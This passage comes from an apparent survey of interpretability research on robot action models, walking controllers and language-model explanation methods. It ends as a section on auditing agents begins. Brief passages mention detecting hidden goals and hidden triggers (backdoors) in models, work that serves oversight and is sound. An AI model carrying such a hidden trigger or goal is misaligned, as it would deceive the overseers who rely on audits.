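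π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, has an action expert with about 300 million parameters and a backbone roughly ten times that size. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, explain how the action expert learns to produce movements, a method known as flow matching. Training mixes a recorded movement x₁ with random noise x₀:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

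Here t is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the change that turns the noise into the movement. When the robot is operating, the action expert starts from pure noise and applies the predicted change in small steps. If one motor command starts at 0.8 and should end at 0.2, the right change is −0.6, or −0.06 in each of ten steps. π0.5 produces 50 successive actions at once, each with three numbers for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. A feature in the action expert may respond to the scene, the instruction, the state of the robot's body or the noise.

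Developers disagree about where the proprioceptive state should enter the model. π0.5 writes it into the prompt as text, rounding each reading to one of 256 values. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous motor commands, converts it into vectors for the language model. Nvidia's GR00T N1 sends it straight to the action network. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls proprioceptive state the least understood input in VLAs, since their backbones learn from huge collections of images and text but not from joint readings.

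One experiment compared versions of π0.5 that were trained to differ only in how they received the robot's state, using 45 simulated kitchen tasks. Without any state, the robot succeeded 54.6% of the time. The best version, which received the state as text, succeeded 57.7% of the time and was the only one with a statistically clear gain. Text helped most with moving objects around, while other ways of supplying the state worked better for hinged objects and for knobs and switches. The state also included the position of the robot's base in the room, so the gain may not come only from information about the robot's body.

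A VLA can evidently do most of these tasks from images, so a readable feature in one may have nothing to do with joint readings. Joint readings written as text also don't fit the perception view neatly, because anyone can read the numbers in the prompt, but reading them doesn't give a picture of the arm.

### What the joint numbers leave out

Consider an arm that moves in a plane and has two segments, each of length 1. If the first joint is at angle a and the second bends by angle b, the hand is at

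x = cos a + cos(a + b)

y = sin a + sin(a + b)

The hand is at (1, 1) when the joints are at 0° and 90°, and also when they are at 90° and −90°. A first-layer unit starts from a weighted sum of the angles, so it can't compute the hand's position, and a feature for "hand above the cup" has to form in a later layer. The first layer is easy to write down, as the distance view implies, but it doesn't contain the information most people would want.

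Joint numbers can also make similar postures look different. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* studies MolmoBot, a VLA that controls an arm whose wrist turns from −172.8° to 172.8°. The two limits differ by 345.6 as numbers, but the wrist's physical positions at those limits are only 14.4° apart.

A complete description of one posture still leaves out its role in the task. An arm may pass through the same position on its way to a cup and on its way back. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot may grasp and release an object in almost the same place. They tell such moments apart by combining the hand's position with camera images and the time elapsed. A person watching a video does much the same without effort, because the video shows how the arm is bent, which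 way it is moving and what is near the hand, though not how hard the gripper is pressing.

### Watching features on video

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA and used video to interpret the features. Their viewer places camera frames above a chart of each feature's activity over time. They counted a feature as interpretable if its activity consistently coincided with an event or a visible state, such as a grasp or an object coming into view. By this standard, 95 of 120 randomly chosen features (79%) were interpretable.

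All 120 features came from layers of π0.5 that process images and text, and none came from its action expert. The camera frames were therefore part of the features' input rather than a rendering of other data. This makes the 79% similar to the results for image networks, and weak evidence about features that depend on joint readings. The researchers also judged the features themselves and did not test whether people could predict a feature's activity.

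The sample covered an earlier and a later layer in each of three models. Across the models, 51 of 60 features were interpretable in the earlier layers and 44 of 60 in the later ones. The distance view predicts a fall, but with samples this small, the fall seen here could easily be due to chance.

Some interpretable features were still very narrow. The researchers call features memorised if they were active through most of a single recording or only in one scene. One feature responds most strongly to grasping chess pieces in a particular office. After π0.5 was trained on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks, a classifier trained on 30 hand-labeled features classified 97% of the features in the model's backbone as memorised. After π0.5 was trained on DROID, which has 1,545 tasks on real robots, a separate classifier put the share at 89%. As in the CoinRun game, more varied training data went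 with more general features, though the use of different classifiers may account for part of the difference.

One of the general features becomes active at every grasp and every placement, so it is active twice when the robot moves one object and four times when it moves two. Another is active when the hand is above an object, just before a grasp. Strengthening it made the robot approach the object and hover there without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying objects made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where it once pushed a basket out of the way. For these two features, a description based on video also predicted how the feature affects the robot's behavior. Other features are associated with failure, and *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) links some of them to one type of failed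 attempt.

### Object or place?

In an ordinary recording, the hand goes to where the object is. Someone watching the video can't tell whether a feature represents the soup can or the spot where it stands. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) separated the two by replaying activity from one task during another. They posted the study in March 2026 and have since revised it. The main experiment ran as follows:

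1. Record the activity in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert while the robot carries out task A.
2. Start task B, in a different scene.
3. At every moment, overwrite the activity in those two layers with the recording from task A.
4. Compare the robot's movements with those it normally makes in each task.

In π0.5, the arm followed task A's path in 99.6% of cases (n = 1,968) and completed task B in 2.6%. Inserting random activity of the same strength produced movements that resembled task A's about half the time, as expected by chance.

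They then tried it on a real arm. When they replayed the activity from block stacking, a robot told to put a soft toy in a bowl stacked blocks instead in all 26 trials. With the tasks reversed, the replay worked in 18 of 26 trials. In another test, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. The arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, and closed on another block if one was there or on empty air otherwise.

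The method partly guarantees this result, because layer 17 is the last of the action expert's 18 layers and very little computation remains between the replayed activity and the motor commands. Replaying the recorded motor commands themselves would also send the arm to the old position. The experiment still helps with labeling. Someone who had watched the original video might have labeled this activity "pick up the block", but "move to this place and close the gripper" predicts the robot's behavior much better.

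Without the replay, the same robot went to the object's new position. So it does use the object's location, but it must do so before the layers that Grant and colleagues overwrote. They also argue that VLAs store movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why many fail when an object is moved slightly. In one example, a robot that normally puts soup in a basket drops it on the floor when the basket is moved five centimetres. The replay result is consistent with this account but can't establish it, because the replay bypasses the steps in which the network would normally adjust to the scene. The researchers also didn't shift a whole scene at once, so the coordinates may be relative to the table or other objects instead of the workspace.

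The effect was 99.8% in X-VLA and 96.4% in OpenVLA-OFT, but these figures exclude moments when the movement fitted both tasks about equally well, which made up 60% of the total in X-VLA. GR00T N1.5 scored 57.0%, not far above chance. SmolVLA scored 52.1%, the average of 78.6% for its action expert and 25.6% for its backbone.

Video can also make it hard to distinguish a stage of a task from the movement that usually goes with it. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* identified activity in MolmoBot's action expert that distinguished reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. When the researchers froze the arm while it was reaching, this activity shifted towards the pattern for grasping, and the share of commands to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. In the training recordings, the arm probably stops when the gripper closes, so a still arm becomes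 a sign of a grasp. The label "active during grasps" would therefore describe this activity well only until the arm stopped for another reason.

### Instructions that are easy to find but have little effect

Instructions are the part of a VLA's input that people can read most easily, and researchers can also find traces of them in the network. Grant and colleagues trained probes on late layers to tell which category of prompt a model had received, such as normal, empty or negated. The probes were right more than 99% of the time, even where the prompt made little difference to the robot's behaviour. For example, π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 attempts when it was told not to. But an empty prompt is easy to distinguish from a full one, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show that the models represented what the instructions meant.

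The instruction matters more for some tasks and models than for others. With an empty prompt, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time on tasks where the scene shows what to do, but 12% of the time on tasks that share a scene and differ only in the goal. For π0.5, an empty prompt reduced success from 91.0% to 31.6% on the first kind of task and from 92.6% to 5.8% on the second.

Wulff and Cangelosi changed the wording of instructions and measured the effect on predicted movements. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, naming an object that wasn't in the scene had comparatively little effect, but swapping directions such as "left" and "right" had a large one. Yet swapping directions hardly changed the overall pattern of activity in GR00T N1.7's action network, so a researcher who looked only for large changes in activity could miss the part of the instruction that matters most.

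### Reading and steering with words

The first attempts to read VLAs borrowed a method from work on language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) lists the tokens each unit promotes and counts a unit as having a pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens have something in common. Units had such patterns about as often after training on robot data as before, although the trained model only had to output movements. Tokens that stand for movements appeared in the lists at every layer, most often in the last.

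The researchers could also use the words to gain some control over OpenVLA. They picked groups of 10 or 20 units with words related to "fast" or "slow" and held their activity at a fixed level. The hand moved on average 28% further when they held the "fast" units fixed than when they held the "slow" ones. Units related to "up" had almost no effect in early layers and a much larger one in late layers.

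The method needs a vocabulary, which π0.5's action expert lacks because it outputs continuous motor commands. Jin and colleagues therefore start from the robot's movements. A program finds the points where the hand's path bends, usually four to seven per attempt, and groups similar ones into events. It then ranks features by whether their activity spikes or changes level at these events. Nobody has to watch a video, but the program misses events that don't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

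Researchers can also steer a robot without knowing what a feature represents. Jin and colleagues strengthened a few features in π0.5's action expert by half and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. Strengthening one feature made the robot lift the bowl an extra 7.2 centimetres, and strengthening another, chosen at random, added 6.1. The robot still completed every trial. The researchers say the meaning of individual features in their study remains unclear.

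Knowing what activity represents doesn't always reveal how changing it will affect the robot. In MolmoBot's action expert, researchers altered the activity as if the wrist had turned by 20° or 40°. The wrist then turned in the opposite direction, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. The altered activity worked like a false sensor reading, and the robot corrected for a rotation that hadn't happened. Activity linked to the gripper worked more like a command, and changing it opened or closed the gripper. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that probes can be equally accurate in both cases.

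### Good reconstructions, failed tasks

An SAE can reproduce a VLA's activity closely and still make the robot fail most of its tasks. The VLA π0.5 normally completed 89.9% of the simulated LIBERO tasks. Grant and colleagues averaged its activity over the 50 action tokens, trained an SAE on the averages and put the SAE's output back into the model. Its success rate fell to 3.3%, although the SAE reproduced more than 95% of the variation by the usual measure.

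Averaging removes the order of events. Suppose a hand moves down by 1 centimetre in each of 25 actions and up by 1 centimetre in each of the next 25. Its average movement is zero, the same as if it had stayed still. In π0.5, the averaged activity was no longer different when the robot was approaching an object, handling it or finishing the task. The other models responded differently, as the table shows.

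| Model | Success with an SAE for each token | Success with an averaged SAE | Single-feature removals with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% | 54% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% | 82% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% | 59% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% | 28% |

The procedure causes part of the damage. The collapse disappeared when Grant and colleagues wrote the SAE's output back into OpenVLA-OFT in a different way. Jin and colleagues had a similar problem with the original OpenVLA, even without averaging. Their SAE reproduced 99.9% of the variation in layer 16, yet the robot never completed a task. They suggest that small errors push a motor command into the wrong one of its 256 steps, and that these mistakes add up as the robot moves.

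The last column of the table gives the share of tests in which removing a feature linked to a concept had no effect on success. Grant and colleagues think the models spread each concept over several features, so the remaining ones can make up for the one removed. In the action networks of π0.5 and GR00T, however, many removals made the robot fail almost completely.

Jin and colleagues found the same contrast inside π0.5. They removed the top features from several rankings, one at a time, and measured how often the robot still succeeded:

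| Feature removed | OpenVLA, layer 31 | π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | π0.5 action expert, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Changes at events | 48.8% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Highly active near events | 63.8% | 94.7% | 0.2% |
| Highly active throughout | 63.5% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Chosen at random | 68.7% | 95.8% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the features that change at events matter more than the others, which suggests that the ranking picks out something useful. In π0.5's action expert, the robot fails whichever ranking the researchers use to choose features, so the failure is weak evidence of what any particular feature represents. The readable features that Swann and colleagues found are in the backbone, where removing a single feature has little effect. Single features matter much more in the action expert, but there is far less evidence that people can read them.

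### Joint angles inside the action network

MolmoBot lets researchers compare two kinds of input within one model. Its backbone receives only images and the instruction, while its action expert also receives the joint angles as numbers. The researchers turned the robot's wrist through its full range and plotted the activity in layer 9 of the action expert. The points formed an open arc, with those for the wrist's two limits far apart. In a simulation without these limits, they then turned the wrist a full circle. The camera images again matched those at the start, and the backbone's activity returned to its starting point, but the action expert's did not, because the joint reading was now 360° higher.

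People can read this arc because the researchers varied one joint and labeled each point with its angle. Finding an unknown feature is harder. MolmoBot's backbone represents even a simple quantity, the distance to an object, along two nearly independent directions, one for distances below about 15 centimetres and one for longer distances. Someone who found only the first might label it "distance to the object", even though it stops changing at longer distances.

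### Walking without a camera

Controllers that receive only the state of the body would be a better test, because images can't explain their features. Many walking robots use such controllers, but there is little evidence on how readable their networks are.

Two studies of simulated walkers found familiar patterns in the movements rather than in the network. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) studied HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose controller receives 17 numbers about its posture and speed. They grouped similar states from 5,000 time steps and found ten phases that tended to follow one another in a regular order. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) also included the controller's actions in the data and rendered the body's posture in each phase. On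 their 0-to-1 score for how regularly one phase leads to another, HalfCheetah scored 0.85, the four-legged Ant 0.46 and the two-legged Walker2D 0.02. These differences arise partly because the score falls when a body stays in one phase for several steps.

The researchers take these phases as a sign that the controller has an understandable internal structure. But the same method would find phases in any regular movement, including a wind-up toy's. They didn't examine the activity of the network's 512 hidden units, so the phases can't show whether any unit is readable.

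*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) compares the activity of single units in HalfCheetah controllers with phases of the gait. It describes only two example units in detail, which is too few to show how readable a typical unit is.

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes a decoder trained on a whole layer in the middle of a network that controls a four-legged robot using only recent body readings. The decoder could reconstruct the shape of the ground, which feet were touching it and outside forces on the robot. After a foot had caught on a step, the controller was sensitive to that leg's readings from the moment it got stuck, which a person reading only the current joint angles would miss.

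*SleepWalking* (2026) describes probes on walking controllers for a humanoid and the Go1, a four-legged robot. In the second hidden layer, a linear probe recovered the direction of gravity relative to the body with an accuracy (R²) of 0.69 for the humanoid and 0.85 for the Go1. The training encouraged the networks to keep this kind of information, so other walking controllers may have less of it. As with speech models, a successful probe doesn't mean that any single unit is readable.

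A direct test would be easy to run on small controllers. The HalfCheetah controller's first layer has 256 units, each with 17 weights, one for each named reading, so a researcher could print the whole layer as 256 bar charts. They could then test whether people predict a unit's activity better from the charts and readings or from a video of the runner. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

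## Do researchers find familiar concepts because they look for them?

Nobody seems to have looked for readable features in HalfCheetah's first layer, so the lack of reported ones is weak evidence about the network. On the search view, the same doubt applies to interpretability as a whole. Researchers may study some kinds of model more than others, use methods that return only concepts they already have, or publish only the features they could label. Any of these habits could make familiar concepts seem more common than they are.

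### Which models researchers study

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews 55 peer-reviewed studies from January 2020 to January 2024. The studies tried to explain attention-based models that take several kinds of input or generate data. Most dealt with images combined with text, or with text alone. The search terms help to explain this, since they included "vision", "audio", "speech", "text" and "image" but not proteins, molecules or robots. A study of a protein language model could match the term "language", while a study of a robot's joint readings might not match any term. Most of the SAE work on proteins and robots also came after the period the review covers.

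In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) conclude that researchers have studied multimodal models less than language models, though they give no count. All three families of models in their survey combine images with text. They left out newer models that both interpret and generate images because they knew of no mechanistic studies of those models. Both reviews support the claim that text and images get most of the attention, but neither measures how much less proteins or joint angles get.

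Studying some models more than others also doesn't by itself explain why those models are easier to read. If researchers studied 100 language models and two robot policies, they would publish far more readable features from the language models, but the share of readable features in each model could still be the same. Swann and colleagues needed only one study to estimate that share for parts of π0.5. Studying a type of model more raises the share only if it leads to better tools, more labels or more skill.

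Something like this may have happened in psychology. Hutmacher (2019), in *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision*, counted studies with a type of sensory memory in the title. Visual memory accounted for 68% of those published by the end of 2007 and 77% of those published since. Textbooks usually explain the emphasis on vision by calling it the most important and most complex sense. Hutmacher thinks tools are part of the reason. A psychologist who tests memory for everyday objects by sight can download thousands of pictures and use software to time them and record the answers. To test the same memory by touch, the psychologist has to buy the objects, store them and hand them over one at a time. Vision researchers then produce more pictures and software, which make later vision studies easier.

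The tools available to researchers have affected which sense they study. Nearly all early experiments on attention used sound, partly because multi-channel tape recorders made it easy to present. This began to change only when computers became common.

Interpretability researchers have similar reasons to choose text and images. They can download SAEs and feature descriptions for language models and use DreamSim to compare pictures, but they have no equivalent tools for joint angles. However, a lack of tools may itself be a sign that something is hard to study. Hutmacher notes that nobody has found a digital way to stimulate taste or smell, despite attempts. DreamSim exists because people can easily judge whether two pictures look alike, so the perception view may explain why the tool was available.

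### Which methods need a concept in advance

A probe can detect only the property that researchers have labeled. Concept vectors have the same limit. To find one for politeness, a researcher collects polite and rude sentences, runs both groups through the model, and calculates

v = (average activity on polite sentences) − (average activity on rude sentences)

The formula returns a direction for any two groups, even sentences written on Mondays and those written on Tuesdays. The researcher therefore has to check that v separates new examples, or that adding it makes the model more polite. Neither check can reveal a concept the researcher hadn't thought of.

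| Method | Does it need a concept in advance? | Where human concepts come in |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes | Labels on the examples |
| Concept vector | Yes | Choice of the two groups |
| Network Dissection | Yes, a whole list | Labels on the images |
| SAE | No | Descriptions of the features, and scores based on them |

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this difference explains the mixed record of SAEs. In one evaluation, researchers built classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's activity directly. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, prompting a language model worked better than using an SAE, both for detecting a concept and for steering a model towards it. In both evaluations, the researchers had chosen the concepts first. SAEs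 have been more useful for open questions, such as which concepts in a headline predict how many people will click on it.

This answers part of the search view, since an SAE can turn up a concept that nobody asked about. But Peng and colleagues use "unknown concept" to mean one that the researcher couldn't have specified beforehand, not one that people lack. Their example is surprise, which a researcher may understand without knowing that it predicts clicks.

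Labelling the features brings human concepts back in. A language model asked to describe a feature will usually name something, even when the feature comes from a network with random weights. Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description in words, and an interpretable feature as one that matches a single concept. By that definition, the shimmering light on water that Olah and colleagues could recognise but not name wouldn't count as a concept until somebody had described it.

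Labels can also influence which SAEs researchers keep. *InterPLM*, for example, chose SAEs by how well they matched Swiss-Prot labels. The design of an SAE also affects what researchers find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a TopK SAE assumes that a feature is rarely both faint and important. If a network relied on faint signals, that SAE would miss them.

### Which results get into papers

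If only 1% of the features in an SAE with 16,384 features were readable, that would still be about 164, more than enough to fill a page with 20 clear examples. Hand-picked examples therefore don't show what a typical feature looks like. Random samples are better, and several researchers have used them, including Swann and colleagues for robots and Heap and colleagues for text.

Researchers do publish disappointing results, such as OpenAI's mostly poor scores for GPT-2 and *InterPLM*'s many unmatched features. It is harder to know how many attempts go unpublished. Aparin and colleagues mention that they left out EnCodec, but other teams may have dropped a model without saying so.

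### The bet that few important concepts are alien

Even without these biases, researchers might find concepts that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide a model's concepts into those people already have and those they don't. People could learn some of the unfamiliar ones with effort or a good explanation. The rest would be "alien concepts", which affect the model's behavior but which people can't understand no matter how good the explanation.

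"A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability" argues that interpretability depends on the conjecture that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. A general form of this conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain class, or most of it in the weak version. It assumes that people have plenty of time, notes, software and good explanations.

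Perhaps any sufficiently general mind can understand any other, much as any general-purpose computer can imitate any other given enough time and memory. But imitation doesn't guarantee understanding. Someone could work through all the multiplications in a small image network on paper and get the right answer without learning why the network classified a picture as a dog. Interpretability may need the principle, but that isn't evidence for it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi haven't yet defined the class of intelligences it covers or argued that it is true.

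The successes so far show that models contain many concepts people can understand. But they come mostly from methods that favour familiar concepts, so they don't settle whether researchers find these concepts because they look for them. Researchers don't yet know how many other concepts models contain or how much those matter.

### Why counting properties doesn't reveal alien concepts

Pierucci and colleagues take the opposite possibility seriously. They use the term xeno-representation for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. If M is the set of all distinctions the model uses and H is the subset that people can interpret, the xeno-representations are

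X = M \ H

meaning everything in M that isn't in H. A model could be far more intelligent than people, have goals they dislike, or suggest ideas they would never have thought of, and X could still be empty. All that matters is whether people have the concept or not.

To show that there is room for such representations, they compare the number of possible properties with the number of possible descriptions. The argument runs as follows:

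1. A property divides a network's internal states into those that have it and those that don't. Any set of states therefore defines a property.
2. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one could put all descriptions in a numbered list: d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on.
3. Suppose the network has infinitely many states, and number some of them s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.
4. Define a property P by going down both lists. State sₙ has P exactly when description dₙ doesn't apply to it.
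5. P differs from the first description at s₁, from the second at s₂, and so on. No description on the list picks out P.

This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, and it is valid. The recipe for P isn't on the list, because it relies on knowing what every description on the list means. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, but the number of properties is still enormous. Ten units that are either on or off have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. Recording whether each state has a given property takes 1,024 bits, and fewer than one property in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter.

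None of this shows that a trained network uses any of the properties that are hard to describe. The same argument applies to a thermometer if we treat temperature as continuous. There are more sets of temperatures than there are descriptions, but nobody takes this as evidence that thermometers use alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions with no significance for the model, and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model represents.

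A more basic problem is also that every feature a trained network computes has a finite description, consisting of the network's weights and the rule for calculating the feature. "States in which feature 4,012 exceeds 0.5" specifies a property exactly, even if nobody knows what the feature responds to. So none of the network's features are among the properties with no finite description. If any features are alien, it is because their only accurate descriptions are too long or too technical to give people a concept. The finite version of the argument is closer to this problem, but it also counts all possible properties rather than only the ones that training produces.

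### Finding a feature without knowing what it means

The more useful part of the proposal is to separate finding a representation from saying what it means. Researchers can refer to a feature by number, record what activates it and measure what happens when they alter it, even if they have no word for what it represents. Similarly, biologists have found patterns of rhythm and tempo in sperm whales' calls, though much of what the calls communicate is still unknown.

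Pierucci and colleagues would look for features with three properties:

- Researchers can find the feature again in different contexts.
- Altering the feature changes the model's computation or behaviour in a consistent way.
- Attempts to describe it are poor or keep changing, while the feature itself stays the same.

They recommend comparing each alteration with a random one of the same size, and choosing candidates on one set of data before testing them on another. Jin and colleagues' bowl-lifting experiment shows why the random comparison matters, since a randomly chosen feature had nearly the same effect as the selected one. The effect doesn't need to make sense to people. For instance, an alteration might make the first and fifteenth words of an answer more likely to contain the letter "a", which researchers can measure without knowing why it happens.

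A polysemantic unit could pass all three tests without representing anything alien. For example, the image unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is a mixture of two ordinary concepts. But researchers can find it every time, removing it may affect the network's answers, and people who see different examples will describe it differently. Pierucci and colleagues would have more confidence in a candidate if several independent methods found it. That would help here, because an SAE might split the unit into a cat feature and a car feature. But an SAE can also leave concepts mixed, so a feature that it doesn't split may still mix several.

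Their own hypothetical example shows how hard it would be to prove that a concept is missing. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes a program's result. "Something overturns an expectation" describes all four, though perhaps not exactly, and somebody might later find a better description. Researchers' failure to describe a feature so far doesn't prove that no description exists.

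### Teaching people what a model has learned

People regularly learn new concepts, and a chess experiment suggests they can learn them from a machine. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They selected concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and illustrated each with a set of positions. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on positions they hadn't seen.

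If the grandmasters learned the concepts, then the concepts were unfamiliar but still within human understanding. The experiment can't show how common such concepts are, because the researchers kept only those they could also teach to another chess network. This would have removed concepts that were hard to teach before any grandmaster saw them. Finding better moves also shows only a limited kind of understanding, since a player may recognise when an idea applies without being able to put it into words.

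In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose inventing words for concepts that people and models don't yet share. They added a new word to a language model and trained only that word's vector, so that using the word in a prompt controlled the length of the answer. But length is a concept people already had. A word for an unfamiliar concept would be of little use to them until they had learned from examples when it applies.

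People can learn a distinction without having a word for it. Russian has different basic words for light and dark blue, and English doesn't, but English speakers can see the difference. A feature without a name may be as easy to point to and learn as dark blue is for an English speaker, or people may be unable to learn it from any number of examples. Researchers could find out by showing people examples, asking them to predict new activations, and measuring whether their accuracy improves with practice.

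### Turning activity into sentences and back

Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) avoid choosing concepts one by one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a list of activations, h, from one layer and writes a short text. The reconstructor reads only the text and produces an estimate, ĥ, of the original activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that let the reconstructor get close:

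share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the squared variation, so its typical error is about 55% (√0.3) of an activation's typical distance from h̄.

The score doesn't quite mean that 60% to 80% of what the model represents fits human concepts. The two parts might also develop a private code, so the researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meanings of the words.

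The verbalizer can also score well by describing the input instead of how the model processes it. The reconstructor is a copy of the model up to the layer in question, so if it received the original passage word for word, it could recompute the activity without any interpretation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation. Quotation can't fully explain the scores, because the verbalizer's texts are under 500 tokens and the researchers trained the NLAs on activity from longer passages.

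Human concepts enter at the start of training. Copies of the model wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise passages and list what a language model would need to consider where each one ends. They trained both parts on these summaries before training them to reconstruct activity. That step alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the style of the summaries persisted afterwards. In early experiments without it, the text in some runs became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't require readable sentences, and the NLAs produce them partly because people chose a readable starting point.

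NLAs can still reveal an ordinary human idea that nobody was looking for, such as "the user is really a Russian speaker." An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's texts mentioned Russian even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

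The details in the texts are less reliable than the themes. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a source that the passage didn't mention. The researchers also tested whether the texts relate to what the model does. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activity and added the difference to the model. Claude then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

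The 20% to 40% that the NLAs fail to recover is the obvious place to look for alien concepts. It may also contain noise, details that didn't fit into the text, and information that longer training would capture, since scores were still rising slowly with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to report the trigger even though other methods can detect it. Researchers could investigate the unrecovered part by removing it from the model's activity and comparing the effect with that of removing random activity of the same size. If removing the unrecovered part changed the model's behaviour much more, that part would contain something worth explaining.

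### Which words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian Lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), gives a much lower figure. It improves on the logit lens, which treats activity in an earlier layer as if it were already in the format of the last one. The researchers measure how a small change in each activation at one layer changes the activations in the final layer, at the same token and later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a grid of numbers, J, and then calculate

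token scores = W · LN(J h)

W and LN are the same final steps as in the logit lens. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activity tends to make the model output, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about citrus fruits, "orange" was the top word in several layers.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in a layer. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in activity. This seems to contradict the results for NLAs, but the two methods measure different things:

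| | Natural Language Autoencoder | Jacobian Lens |
|---|---|---|
| What has to carry the information | A text of up to 500 tokens | About 25 single-token directions |
| How researchers rebuild the activity | With a trained language model | By adding up the directions |
| Share of variation recovered | 60–80% | At most 10% |

Twenty-five separate words can't express relations, quotations or guesses about what comes next the way a paragraph can. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, so the 10% figure is not an estimate of how much of the model people could understand.

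The small share that the lens captures does seem to matter for what the model says about itself. The researchers split the activity for a concept, such as a particular sport, into the part that the lens captures, typically 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and tried to change its answer. Swapping in the part that the lens captures put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder.

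Most of what lies outside the lens is also familiar. When the researchers compared it with SAE features, they found mainly grammar and bookkeeping, which people can describe even if the model isn't about to mention them. Suppressing the strongest lens directions hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, but severely reduced accuracy on questions that take several steps of reasoning. A model can evidently do a lot without the activity the lens reads, so a researcher who looked only there would miss part of what the model does.

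Both methods could also widen the gap between text and other inputs. The lens ranks words in the model's vocabulary, and the verbalizer starts as a copy of a model that can already write. The methods can cover other kinds of data if a language model reads that data. For example, the lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had identified a protein's function from its raw sequence. But a walking controller that receives joint angles and outputs motor commands has no words to rank and can't write an explanation, so neither method would work on it without changes.

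## Auditing agents that act through channels people cannot perceive

Systems that don't use words are hard to check for hidden or dangerous behaviour. In an ordinary (black-box) audit, auditors choose the inputs and study the outputs. In a white-box audit, they also examine the system's internals (its weights and activations), for example to find out whether a model has a hidden goal or why a robot dropped a cup.

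Some agents act through channels that people can't perceive directly:

- Motor commands are the numbers that control a robot's movements.
- Biological sequences, such as the proteins that a design model proposes, are strings of letters whose effects depend on chemistry.
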